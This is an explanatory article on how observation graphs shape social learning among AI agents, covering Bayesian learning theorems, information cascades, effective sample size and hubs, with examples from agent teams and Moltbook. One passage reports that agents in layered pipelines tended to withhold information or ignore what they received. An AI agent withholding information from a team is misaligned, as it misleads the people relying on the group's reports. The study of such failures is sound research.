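# Observation graphs among AI agents: which ones pool dispersed evidence and which concentrate influence in hubs

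## Observation graphs and what it means to pool evidence

An observation graph records who sees whose output in a group. Economists use these graphs to study social learning, which is how people form beliefs by watching and talking to one another, and computer scientists now use them to study groups of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, takes actions and writes messages. When several agents work on one problem, each usually sees the output of only some of the others. The group may settle on the answer that its scattered evidence supports, or on whatever a few widely seen members said early on. The graph strongly affects which of these happens, but it is not the only factor.

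*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh, Lobel and Ozdaglar), a 2008 working paper with a 2011 journal version, proves a central theorem on the subject. It models a long line of agents who act one after another. Each receives a noisy clue about which of two actions is better, sees what some earlier agents chose, and then chooses. The economists Bala and Goyal had already shown that when agents follow simple rules of thumb, a "royal family", a small set of agents whom everybody observes, can keep them from learning the truth. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a royal family doesn't prevent learning if there is no limit to how strong a clue can be and later agents also see someone recent. This is because the agents reason correctly about where information comes from. They recognise that everyone has watched the same few sources and adjust the weight they give those sources.

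### Arrows and shapes

An arrow from agent A to agent B means that B sees what A says or does, so information flows along the arrow. Most papers on AI agents use the same convention and call the graph a "communication topology". In *Topology Matters* (2025), for example, which measures how private data leak through groups of agents, an edge means that the agent at its head observes the output of the agent at its tail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, also draw an arc from j to i when i has seen a message from j, but they write the arc's weight with i before j, which can confuse readers.

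A hub is an agent whose output is seen by far more of the group than is typical, so it has many outgoing arrows. *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, 2010) uses the word more broadly, to cover both "mavens", who have many incoming arrows and so collect information, and "social connectors", who have many outgoing arrows and so spread it. The lead agent of an AI system is often both.

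A handful of shapes recur. With nine agents they look like this:

| Graph | What each agent sees | Arrows |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Chain | Only the agent just before it | 8 |
| Full history | Every earlier agent | 36 |
| Star | The hub sees the other eight; they see only the hub | 16 |
| Ring | Its two neighbours | 18 |
| Complete graph | Everyone else | 72 |
| Hierarchy | One agent at the top sees two supervisors, who see three workers each | 8 |
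| Heavy-tailed network | Mostly a few hubs; hardly anyone sees the remaining agents | varies |

In chains and full histories, agents must speak in order, since each can see only the messages of those who have already spoken. Stars, rings and complete graphs usually run in rounds, so two connected agents can each read the other's last message.

A lead agent with subagents forms a star. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, subagents do a side task separately and return a summary to the session that called them (Anthropic, *Run agents in parallel*). Claude Code also has experimental "agent teams", in which teammates message each other directly and can share a task list (Anthropic, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*). This is close to a complete graph with a shared file added. Multi-agent debate is also a complete graph, because several agents answer a question, read all the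 other answers and revise their own. A shared file or message board gives later readers the full history if they read all of it. *ST-EVO* (2026) gives ChatDev, a system that hands a software project from one role to the next, as an example of a chain.

Hierarchies exist largely because language models can take in only so much text at once. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) states that in a star, the combined length of the reports must fit into the hub's context window. A tree of small hubs avoids that limit, but each report then passes through several rounds of summarising, each of which can lose information. A chain also avoids the limit, but it has the most rounds of summarising.

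Heavy-tailed networks appear even where nobody designs the graph, as on Moltbook, a platform where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) counts 174,458 agents on the platform in early 2026, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top tenth of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions. These networks capture only part of the observation graph because they record comments and replies, which show that the writer saw a post, but miss agents that read it without commenting. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) also points out that outsiders cannot tell how far Moltbook's agents act on their own decisions and how far their users steer them.

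### When the label and the graph differ

The name of a network's shape is a poor guide to which agents see which messages. *COOP²* (2026), a study of cooperation among agents, has a "chain" in which each agent observes all previous messages, which is a full history. Microsoft describes the "group chat" pattern in its Agent Framework as a shared conversation, and explains that the software connects the agents in a star, with an orchestrator in the middle that picks the next speaker. Because the agents share the conversation, the observation graph is close to a full history despite the star wiring.

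The order in which agents speak also matters. In the star that *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* analyses, the outer agents send their outputs straight to the hub. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), an experiment with five agents on one model, instead has the hub speak first. The four outer agents then decide after hearing it, and the hub makes the final decision. Their replies may therefore contain the hub's own opinion. If the hub treats them as independent despite this shared origin, it is double counting.

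Even a correct graph shows only the routes influence could take. An operator can read the declared topology from a configuration file before anything runs, but *MESA* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, stresses that the file does not determine which messages affect the output. Kaixuan Liu and colleagues build the same distinction into their model by using two graphs. The first records exposure, meaning what each agent has seen. The second records realized influence, meaning how much each source moves each reader. Its arrows are a subset of those in the first, since an agent that has seen many messages may respond to only one.

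Logs of real systems often don't record the graph. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote software that reconstructs it from messages and compared types of failure across graph shapes in 851 logged runs, as described in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*. In layered pipelines, where work moves forward through stages, agents tended to withhold information or ignore what they received. Where agents shared a pool of messages, later agents tended to reinterpret what earlier agents had meant. Different shapes often come from different software, which alone could produce such a pattern, so the team also ran all the shapes in a single framework. They report that the associations stayed qualitatively the same.

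### Private signals and the nine-agent example

A private signal is evidence that one agent holds and the others do not see directly. Suppose nine agents investigate whether a software update caused an outage, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each agent reads a different log file, which points to the right answer with probability 0.65. Given the true answer, the errors are independent, so one misleading file does not make another more likely.

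The convenient unit for such evidence is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Even odds give a log-odds of zero. From there, a file that points to yes raises the log-odds to ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62, and a file that points to no lowers it by the same amount. If the signals are independent, applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, means adding each signal's contribution to the log-odds. If seven files point to yes and two to no, the two cancel two of the seven, and the remaining five give a total of about 3.1, which is a 0.96 probability of yes. A split of five to four leaves one file and a probability of only 0.65.

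Because all nine signals are equally strong, the sign of the total always matches the majority. Someone who held all nine files could therefore do no better than follow the majority, which is right with probability 0.83, and no graph can raise the group's accuracy above that. An agent that uses only its own file is right with probability 0.65, so accuracy under different graphs in this example falls mostly between these two numbers.

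Larger groups can reach higher accuracy by pooling their signals. With 25 agents, the majority is right with probability 0.94, and with 101 the probability exceeds 0.99. This follows from Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which Acemoglu and colleagues use as their benchmark. If every member sincerely reports an independent signal that is better than chance, a large enough group almost certainly gets the answer right. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for agents in an observation graph, because they report after seeing one another instead of reporting only what they saw themselves.

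### What an agent can pass on

An agent can send a bare choice, a stated belief, or the evidence itself. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem, agents see only choices. A choice of yes may rest on one log file or on eight, and the receiving agent has to infer which from what it knows about the sender's position in the graph.

A stated belief also conveys how strong the evidence is, but not where it came from. Suppose that two agents each report a probability of 0.78 for yes, which is what two agreeing files justify. If the agents read four different files between them, a reader should put the probability of yes at 0.92. If they had one file in common, the reports are based on three files and the probability should be 0.86. If both read the same two files, it should stay at 0.78. The reader sees the same two reports in all three cases and cannot distinguish the cases without provenance, the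 record of which original observations each report is based on.

Passing on the evidence itself solves this if each piece is labeled. In one model in the survey by Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, messages are rich enough for agents to "tag" every signal, so nobody mistakes a repeat for new evidence. But signals travel only one link per period and agents are penalized for waiting, so some may decide early, on little evidence. With tagged signals and truthful reports, a large group gets the answer right only if nearly all its members hear many signals before they act. In practice, this requires most of them to be a short distance from a hub that has collected information.

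Language-model agents mix these kinds of message. Agents in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* send text and a declared numerical belief, while those in *Corrupting Ties* send a decision and a justification, which may or may not contain the underlying evidence. In *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents hold separate pieces of a data set and can forward them by direct message, broadcast or shared file. The summary a subagent returns to its lead is harder to classify. It can carry evidence, but if it merges several findings, it loses the labels unless the subagent takes care to keep them.

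### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how much of its evidence a group uses. It is the number of equally weighted, independent signals that would be as accurate as the group. It has two standard forms, one for unequal influence and one for shared errors.

Take a group that estimates a quantity, and suppose that its final estimate is a weighted average of its members' initial signals. Each member's share is its influence weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the signals are independent and each has variance s², the variance of the estimate is s² times the sum of the squared weights, as Kaixuan Liu and colleagues set out. An equal average of N signals has variance s²/N. Setting the two equal gives

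N_eff = 1 / (sum of squared influence weights).

Nine agents with equal weights of 1/9 have an effective sample size of 9. If a hub has weight 1/2 and the other eight agents have 1/16 each, the squared weights add up to 0.281 and the effective sample size is 3.6.

This measures the precision of an average, and it can overstate how well a group chooses between two answers. If the nine investigators vote with those same weights, the other eight can at best tie with the hub, and only when all of them disagree with it. If a coin toss breaks ties, the group is right with probability 0.66, hardly better than the hub alone. Three independent agents with equal votes are right with probability 0.72.

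The second form covers agents that have equal weight but tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two of n agents have correlation r, the variance of their average is s²/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r, and so

N_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

For nine agents and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 3.5, about as bad as the hub with half the weight. Adding agents helps very little, since 900 of them give just under 5 and the result can never exceed 1/r. This is a practical worry for AI agents because members of a group often run on the same underlying model. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's teammates use the lead's current model unless someone specifies another.

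Unequal weights and correlation can occur together. If every pair of agents has the same correlation r, the effective sample size is 1/[r + (1 − r)Q], where Q is the sum of the squared weights. With r = 0.2, nine agents are worth about 2.4 independent ones if the hub has half the weight and the other eight share the rest equally.

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), a study of talk on Moltbook, applies both ideas to its own data, with accounts in place of agents. Its 239 relevant replies came from 140 accounts, an average of 1.71 each. If all of an account's replies count as one observation, the second formula with r = 1 reduces the 239 replies to 140 observations. That assumes the accounts were equally active, but the ten busiest wrote 30% of the replies. The sum of the accounts' squared shares was 0.0150, which gives an effective number of about 66. The study treats 1.71 as the largest factor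 by which this dependence could inflate its variance, but with accounts this unequal, the worst case is roughly twice that.

### Access and weighting

A group can fail to pool its evidence because the evidence does not reach the agents that decide, or because those agents weight it incorrectly. Whether the evidence reaches them depends on the graph, the order of speaking and the kind of message. How they weight it depends on the agents themselves. In the example of the nine investigators, the second failure can reduce accuracy more than the first. Suppose that the hub decides for everyone. If it sees only its own file and two others, and weights the three equally, it is right with probability 0.72. If it sees all nine files but gives its own file half of the total weight, it is right with probability 0.66.

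## When Bayesian agents learn the truth from one another's actions

A group can waste most of its evidence even when every member reasons perfectly. The clearest case is an information cascade, in which a run of agents rationally ignore their own signals and repeat earlier actions. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone starts with a 0.51 probability that restaurant A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable.

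Suppose that 99 of 100 people have tips favouring B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person infers the first tip from that choice. The two tips cancel, so the second person also chooses A because of its slight initial advantage. The third person learns nothing from the second choice, because the second person would have chosen A with either tip. The third is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after, so all 100 choose A. If the second person had followed their own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after.

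### A cascade with log files

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses a model that fits the outage example. Agents answer yes or no in turn. Each sees its own log file and all the earlier answers, but not the other agents' files. Each file points to the right answer with probability 0.65. Suppose agents follow their own file when the evidence is evenly balanced.

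The first agent gives the answer that its file supports. The second agent also follows its own file, even if that file disagrees with the first answer and leaves the evidence balanced. If the first two answers agree, the third agent knows that two files support the same answer and that its own file can't outweigh them, so it repeats that answer whatever its file contains. The third answer therefore tells later agents nothing new, and each of them repeats it for the same reason. If the first two answers disagree, they cancel, and the third agent is in the position of the first. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one answer leads by two.

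Two files in a row are both right with probability 0.65² and both wrong with probability 0.35². Otherwise they cancel and the race starts again. The probability that the cascade is correct is therefore

0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.78.

Nine independent votes do better, at 0.83, and more agents would improve the vote further, but the cascade stays at 0.78 however long the line grows. The third agent is already in the cascade with probability 0.55, and on average fewer than four files affect anyone's answer before the cascade starts. The order of the files also matters. Everyone from the third agent on says yes if the first four files point to yes, yes, no and no, but says no if those files arrive in reverse order.

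The rule for breaking ties affects how often a cascade is correct. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assume that an undecided agent tosses a coin, and their formula then gives a correct cascade with a probability of only 0.69. The coin sometimes makes the second agent repeat the first answer against its own file, and the third agent then joins a cascade that only one file supports. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the second agent is slightly overconfident and always follows its own file in a tie, everyone after it makes better decisions.

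Better evidence can also make the group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that the first agent's file is right with probability 0.66 instead of 0.65. Every later agent then follows the first, even when its own file points to a different answer. The group's accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.66 because it uses only one file. The survey calls such a first agent a "fashion leader", and notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior. Letting a slightly stronger model answer first could likewise make a team of AI agents less accurate if they share only their choices and reason in this way.

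Cascades are fragile, however, because a thousand agents may give the same answer when the evidence favors it by only two files. If someone publishes a file that supports the other answer, the lead shrinks to one and the next agent again uses its own evidence.

Cascades also depend on coarse messages, such as yes-or-no answers. If the agents stated probabilities instead, each could infer the evidence in the previous agent's file from the change in the stated belief, and the evidence would keep accumulating. According to the survey, cascades cannot occur when actions always respond to private signals, even if only slightly.

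### The model of Acemoglu and colleagues

In both 1992 papers, every agent sees all earlier actions. Acemoglu and colleagues also have agents choose one after another, but allow almost any observation graph.

The model has an infinite line of agents, each of which acts once. The unknown state θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent n receives a private signal sₙ, then chooses an action xₙ, also 0 or 1. Its payoff is 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Given the state, the signals are independent draws from the same distribution, F₀ if the state is 0 and F₁ if it is 1. The two distributions differ, so signals carry some information, but no signal proves which state is the true one.

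Agent n also sees the actions of a set of earlier agents, its neighbourhood B(n). This set is random, with probability distribution Qₙ, and is independent of the signals and of the other neighbourhoods. A fixed graph is the special case in which each distribution allows only one set. All agents know all the distributions, but only agent n knows which neighbourhood it received. It also knows which agent took each action it sees.

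The agents play a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so each one chooses the action more likely to be right, given its signal, the actions it sees and a correct understanding of how the others choose. No agent gains by misleading later ones, since its payoff doesn't depend on what others do.

An agent's private belief is the probability of state 1 given only its own signal, and its social belief is the probability of state 1 given only the actions it sees. The agent chooses 1 if the two beliefs add up to more than 1, and 0 if they add up to less. Equivalently, it chooses 1 if the sum of their log-odds is positive, and 0 if the sum is negative. Asymptotic learning occurs if the probability that agent n's action xₙ matches the state θ tends to 1 as n grows.

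### Who sees someone new, and how strong a signal can be

A graph has expanding observations if, for every fixed number K, the probability that agent n sees nobody numbered K or higher tends to zero:

lim Qₙ(max B(n) < K) = 0 as n → ∞.

If the neighbourhood is empty, its maximum counts as zero, so an agent that sees nobody counts against the condition.

For observations to expand, agents needn't see anyone close to them in the line. If agent n saw only the agent numbered √n, rounded down, observations would still expand, even though agent 1,000,000 would see only agent 1,000. Observations also expand if odd-numbered agents see only odd-numbered ones and even-numbered agents see only even-numbered ones, so the graph needn't be connected.

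Observations fail to expand exactly when the graph has an excessively influential group, which is a finite set of agents such that infinitely many others each have at least some fixed positive probability of seeing no one outside it. A hub doesn't necessarily form such a group. If every later agent sees agent 1 and the agent just before itself, agent 1 is a hub, but observations still expand because each agent also sees a recent one.

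The other condition concerns the likelihood ratio of a signal, which is its probability if the state is 0 divided by its probability if the state is 1. Private beliefs are bounded if this ratio stays between two positive, finite numbers. They are unbounded if the ratio can be both arbitrarily close to zero and arbitrarily large. If signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence for only one of the two states, private beliefs are neither bounded nor unbounded.

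The log files give bounded beliefs because their likelihood ratio is always 0.54 or 1.86. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of unbounded beliefs, in which signals make an agent's private belief equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent relying only on its own signal is right with probability 0.75. About one agent in fifty is more than 99% sure of an answer, but none is certain.

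### Theorem 1: a fixed set of sources isn't enough

If observations do not expand, asymptotic learning doesn't occur in any equilibrium. Infinitely many agents then have at least some fixed probability ε of seeing nobody beyond the first K agents. When this happens, they can do no better than if they had read all K agents' signals along with their own. A finite number of inconclusive signals leaves some chance of error, so their accuracy is then at most some number P below 1. Even if they were always right otherwise, their overall accuracy could not exceed 1 − ε + εP.

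In the log-file example, suppose that late agents have a 10% chance of seeing only the first eight agents. With those agents' files and its own, an agent can reach an accuracy of at most 0.83. Late agents' overall accuracy is therefore at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.83, or about 0.98. Learning fails in the theorem's sense, though the loss of accuracy is small.

### Theorem 2: the improvement principle

If private beliefs are unbounded and observations expand, asymptotic learning occurs in every equilibrium. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this by showing that each agent is more accurate than the agents it sees, and that these improvements accumulate.

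An agent that sees only one other agent, which is right with probability α, can match that accuracy by copying it. It can do better by copying except when its own signal is strong enough to outweigh the action it sees. Because beliefs are unbounded, such signals occur for any α below 1, so the agent's accuracy is strictly higher than α. The proof shows that the gain is at least (1 − α)²/8 times the smaller of two probabilities: that of a private belief below (1 − α)/2 when the state is 1, and that of a private belief above (1 + α)/2 when the state is 0. Both are probabilities of strong but misleading signals, which are rarer than strong correct ones, so the bound is conservative.

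When private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each agent sees only the choice of the agent before it, an agent whose predecessor is right with probability α is right with probability α + (1 − α)². The first agent's accuracy is 0.75, the second's 0.81, the third's 0.85 and the tenth's 0.93. Accuracy approaches 1 as the chain grows, even though each agent receives only a yes or no from one other agent.

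In a chain with the log files, by contrast, accuracy stays at 0.65 however long the chain is. The previous agent's answer and an agent's own file are equally reliable, so the agent gains nothing by combining them.

Seeing more agents cannot hurt a Bayesian agent on average. It could always ignore everyone except the most accurate agent it sees, so it does at least as well as if it saw only that one.

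With expanding observations, these gains accumulate. Suppose everyone after some point in the line is right with probability at least φ. Agents much further along almost certainly see someone beyond that point, so their accuracy exceeds φ by a definite amount. The same argument then applies to the agents who see them. With unbounded beliefs, improvement is possible at every accuracy below 1, so accuracy approaches 1 along the line.

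### How Bayesian agents read a hub

The proof avoids calculating agents' beliefs because they can be counterintuitive. Acemoglu and colleagues show this with eight agents whose private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Agents 2 to 7 see only the action of agent 1, which makes agent 1 a hub. Agent 8 sees the actions of all seven.

Suppose that agents 1 to 4 choose 0 and agents 5 to 7 choose 1. Although 0 has a majority of four to three, agent 8 should give state 1 a probability of 0.96. The three dissenters chose 1 after seeing the hub choose 0, so they must have had strong evidence. Each dissent is seven times as likely if the state is 1 as if it is 0. Each agent who chose 0 after seeing the hub do so may simply have followed it, so that choice favours 0 by only five to three. The hub's own choice favours 0 by three to one. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 25 to 1 in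 favour of state 1.

If only the hub's action changes, from 0 to 1, agents 2 to 4 become the dissenters and agents 5 to 7 the possible followers. Four of the seven votes are now for 1, but agent 8 should give state 1 a probability of only 0.04, far lower than when the hub chose 0.

Bayesian agents can adjust for a hub in this way only if they know who saw whom. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier model by Smith and Sørensen, in which agents see a sample of past actions without knowing who took them. In that model, learning fails whenever later agents see one individual's actions disproportionately often.

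### The threshold at C = 1

Some random graphs lie close to the border between Theorems 1 and 2. Corollary 1 covers the case where beliefs are unbounded and agent n sees each earlier agent independently with probability A/(n − 1)^C, where A and C are positive constants. Learning occurs if C is below 1 and fails if C is 1 or more.

The average number of agents that agent n sees is A(n − 1)^(1 − C). If C is below 1, this number grows without limit, and the chance of seeing only early agents approaches zero. If C equals 1, the average stays at A, and a late agent has a probability of about e^(−A) of seeing nobody. If C is above 1, late agents almost always see nobody. Learning therefore fails above the threshold because too many agents see nobody, not because a few early agents dominate.

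The threshold is mathematically sharp, but it can make little practical difference. If C is 1 and agents see three others on average, about 5% of late agents see nobody. With the evenly spread private beliefs, those agents are right with probability 0.75, so the average accuracy of late agents cannot exceed 0.988. With an average of five observations, the limit is 0.998.

For fixed graphs, Corollary 2 gives a similar test. An agent's information depth is the length of the longest chain of observations that ends with it. With unbounded beliefs, learning occurs if and only if this depth grows without limit along the line. If a thousand workers answer without seeing anyone and report to one lead agent, the lead can be almost certain of the truth, but the workers are no better informed than before. This wide, shallow graph fails the test because the test covers every agent, though the user of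 an AI team may care only about the lead's answer.

### Theorem 3: weak signals stop most graphs from learning

If private beliefs are bounded, asymptotic learning fails in three broad classes of graph. In the first, every agent sees the full history of actions. In the second, no agent sees more than one other agent. In the third, there is a fixed limit on how many agents each one sees, and with probability 1 the position of the latest agent seen grows without bound as the line gets longer. Corollary 3 shows that learning also fails when each agent sees a fixed number of randomly chosen predecessors.

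When agents see all earlier actions, learning stops, as it did with the log files, once the social belief is too strong for any private signal to overturn. Actions then no longer reveal signals, and the belief stays where it is, short of certainty. When each agent sees only one predecessor, it can improve on that predecessor's accuracy only up to a limit, because even its strongest signal may be too weak to justify overriding an accurate predecessor.

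Acemoglu and colleagues argue by contradiction that learning fails when signals are bounded and each agent observes a limited number of others. Suppose learning did occur. Late agents would almost always be right, so anyone who saw several of them all choose 1 would be nearly certain of state 1, and no bounded signal could change its mind. But even when the state is 0, there is a positive probability that misleading signals lead a long initial run of agents all to choose 1. Everyone after them would then choose 1 as well, which contradicts the claim that late agents are almost always right.

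### Theorem 4: rare isolation rescues learning

Theorem 4 shows that weak signals don't always prevent learning. In its simplest case, agent n sees nobody with a small probability r(n) and otherwise sees the full history. Asymptotic learning occurs, however weak the signals, if r(n) tends to zero but the sum of all the r(n) is infinite. Setting r(n) = 1/n satisfies both conditions, but with r(n) = 1/n² the sum is finite, so isolated agents eventually stop appearing and a wrong cascade can last.

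In a cascade of yes answers, the agents who see the history all say yes, whatever their log files contain. An isolated agent doesn't know about the cascade and follows its own file. If it says no, later agents can tell that it was isolated, because nobody else would have said no, and they can give its answer the full weight of a new file. Another yes is only weak evidence for yes, since it probably came from an agent in the cascade. If the cascade is wrong, 65% of the isolated agents will say no, and their answers will eventually overturn it.

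The general proof uses the fact that the social belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. But isolated agents keep appearing, and some of them contradict the prevailing view. As long as the belief stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, each contradiction moves it by at least some fixed amount, so it can only converge to 0 or 1. Bayesian updating rules out convergence to certainty in the wrong answer.

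Instead of being completely isolated, an agent can see a small group of others that is "nonpersuasive", meaning that the agent's own signal may still decide its action whatever the group does. *Social Networks* (Lobel, 2009), the doctoral thesis of one of the theorem's four authors, describes the condition as infinitely many agents observing neighbours who are "not sufficiently persuasive". Suppose that half the log files are right with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.8, and each agent knows which kind it has. An agent that sees only the first answer, which is right with probability 0.7, will still follow its own file if that file is right with probability 0.8.

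Learning that depends on isolated agents can be very slow. If agent n is isolated with probability r(n) = 1/n, only about seven of the first thousand agents are isolated on average, and about 14 of the first million.

### Why the isolation has to be random

A designer might prefer to choose the isolated agents in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a graph in which every prime-numbered agent sees nobody, and point out that asymptotic learning fails. If the other agents can see everyone else's actions, they do well because they have an endless supply of independent signals. But the isolated agents are right only as often as their own signals are. In the log-file example, agent 1,000,003, whose number is prime, has an accuracy of 0.65. Because there is always another prime further along, the accuracy of agent n never settles at 1.

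Random isolation avoids this by spreading the risk of isolation across agents. Some agents always end up isolated, but the chance that any particular agent is one of them shrinks to zero the later that agent acts. Every late agent is therefore almost certain to be right, as judged before the random draw that decides who is isolated.

Randomness is therefore needed because the strict definition of success doesn't allow agents at fixed positions to be isolated and left more likely to be wrong. If it were enough for almost all agents to be right, isolating those at prime-numbered positions would work too, because primes become rarer along the line. A designer who cares only about the final answer can choose which agents to isolate. Banerjee similarly suggests that people might all agree, before they know their places in the line, to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If the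 first 100 agents with log files answer alone, everyone after them can be right with probability above 0.99.

Guo, Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks*, use the less strict definition and study agents with bounded signals who act in a random order. When two agents are connected, only the one who acts later sees the other's action. Learning fails on a complete graph because of cascades. They prove that it succeeds if one adds "guinea pigs", agents with only one connection, as long as their number grows without limit as the network does, however slowly. They also show that for learning to succeed in a random order, a network must contain a set of agents with no connections among themselves, and this set must keep growing as the network does.

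### When better signals or a different order change the result

A hub's persuasiveness depends on the quality of everyone's evidence, which can produce a perverse result. Guo and colleagues construct a network in which an early hub sees four agents and then acts. Each member of a middle group sees the hub and one separate agent. A collector sees the whole middle group, and everyone else follows the collector in a chain.

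If each signal is right with probability 0.65, the hub is right with probability 0.76. A middle agent whose own signal and separate source both contradict the hub has stronger evidence than the hub's action provides, so it goes against the hub. The collector therefore gets new information from the middle group and, if the group is large, almost certainly finds the truth. If each signal is right with probability 0.8, the hub's accuracy rises to 0.94, and its action just outweighs two opposing signals. The middle agents then all copy the hub, the collector learns nothing new from them, and the accuracy of everyone who follows stays at 0.94. The middle agents start always copying the hub when signal accuracy passes about 0.789.

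The order in which agents act can also determine whether they learn the truth on networks with many hubs. In *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network*, Lu, Chong and colleagues (2024) study heavy-tailed networks produced by preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to connect to agents that already have many connections. If each newcomer makes a fixed number of connections, almost all agents can learn the truth under a carefully designed order of decisions, but not if they act in a random order or in the order in which they joined.

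### Applying the theorems

The table applies the theorems to several graphs. The last column gives the long-run accuracy of an agent with a log file, assuming that agents follow their own file when the evidence is balanced.

| What each agent sees | Observations expand? | Unbounded beliefs | Bounded beliefs | Accuracy with log files |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Only the agent just before it (chain) | Yes | Learns | Fails | 0.65 |
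| Every earlier agent (full history) | Yes | Learns | Fails | 0.78 |
| One earlier agent, picked at random | Yes | Learns | Fails | 0.65 |
| Agent 1 and the agent just before it | Yes | Learns | Fails | 0.72 |
| Only the first eight, who act alone | No | Fails | Fails | 0.83 |
| Full history, with rare random isolation | Yes | Learns | Learns | Tends to 1 |

Adding a hub to a chain raises its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.72, because agents know that everyone has seen agent 1 and interpret the latest action accordingly. The graph in which everyone sees only the first eight agents is the only one in the table with an excessively influential group, yet only the graph with random isolation is more accurate. Its eight fixed sources answered independently, while most of the agents in a full history copied. The theorems establish whether accuracy tends to 1 in an endless line but do not rank graphs for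 a team of nine, so a graph that fails can still be the best one available.

### What the theorems take for granted

The model has only two possible answers, or states, and all its agents want the same thing. Relaxing either assumption changes the results. Chen (2026) notes in *Herding with Multiple States* that unbounded beliefs still guarantee learning when there are more than two states, but that a weaker condition is enough. Whether agents learn can also depend on their available actions and their initial beliefs. In one of Chen's examples, with three states and two actions, agents learn when they start with almost any belief outside a certain region, but can herd on the wrong action when they start with other beliefs.

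Lobel's thesis finds that diverse preferences help agents learn when everyone sees the full history, but hinder learning when each agent sees only one neighbour. In the second case the improvement principle can fail, because copying a neighbour with different preferences doesn't guarantee an equally good result.

For agents who share an aim and choose between two answers, the positive result in Theorem 2 rests on four premises:

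1. Signals are independent given the truth, and some of them are decisive. If agents share an error, adding more of them doesn't remove it. If no signal is ever strong enough to overturn a confident majority, most ordinary graphs stop short of certainty.

2. Agents know how their observations arise. They know whose actions they see and what those agents were likely to have seen. Guo and colleagues cite work by Bohren showing that learning can go wrong if agents badly misjudge how many others act on private signals alone.

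3. Agents weight their own evidence correctly against that of others. An agent that always defers reveals nothing new to those who come later. One that never defers reveals its signal but gives up the accuracy it could have gained from the group.

4. New observations keep arriving. Late agents must see beyond a fixed early set, and the agents they see must have consulted evidence of their own. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows how easily this can fail in the simple cascade model. If private signals cost even a little to obtain, everyone from the second agent on skips the cost and follows the first, so the whole line relies on one signal.

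## How slowly and incompletely Bayesian agents learn

Asymptotic learning is a property of an infinite sequence of agents, so an operator can't use it to predict how well ten or a thousand agents will do. Two graphs can both guarantee it and still need very different numbers of agents to reach the same accuracy. On some graphs, agents fail to use nearly all of the group's evidence even though each one reasons perfectly.

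### One predecessor, recent or random

*Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks* (Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2009) compares a chain with random sampling, in which each agent sees one predecessor chosen uniformly at random. If private beliefs are unbounded, agents learn in both networks, but at very different speeds.

Suppose again that private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a chain, if an agent errs with probability e, the next agent errs with probability e − e². With random sampling, the error probability falls by only e²/n from agent n to agent n + 1, because agent n + 1 has a 1/n chance of seeing agent n and otherwise draws from the same agents as agent n did. The error probability therefore shrinks like 1/n in the chain but like 1/log n with random sampling. The thousandth agent is right with probability 0.999 in the chain and 0.92 with random sampling.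 Reaching an accuracy of 0.99 takes about 94 agents in the chain and about 10⁴¹ with random sampling.

Learning is slow under random sampling because agents continue to observe early, inaccurate sources. In a group of a thousand, about seven agents on average observe the first one, whereas each agent in a chain has at most one observer. Lobel and colleagues infer that groups learn more slowly when the same individuals inform many others.

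The general result assumes two equally likely states and continuous private beliefs. Strong misleading signals must also not be too rare, meaning that their probability falls no faster than the distance from certainty raised to some power K. The error is then at most of order n^(−1/(K+1)) in a chain and (log n)^(−1/(K+1)) with random sampling. These bounds are conservative. For evenly spread beliefs, K = 2 and the bound in a chain is of order n^(−1/3), though the true error is close to 1/n.

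In the chain, the probability of error falls roughly as 1/n, so the expected number of wrong choices grows without limit, from about five among the first thousand agents to about 12 among the first million. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) ask whether a planner who sees every action could make this total finite by choosing what to tell each agent. They assume two states and private beliefs that fall below x with probability roughly proportional to x^α when x is near zero. Earlier work by Rosenberg and Vieille implies that the total is finite if α is below 1 and infinite otherwise, whether agents see the full history or only their predecessor. Brandl and colleagues prove that when α is at least 1, no disclosure policy makes the total finite. Precise information keeps an agent from erring, but also leads it to ignore its own signal, so the planner learns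 little from its action.

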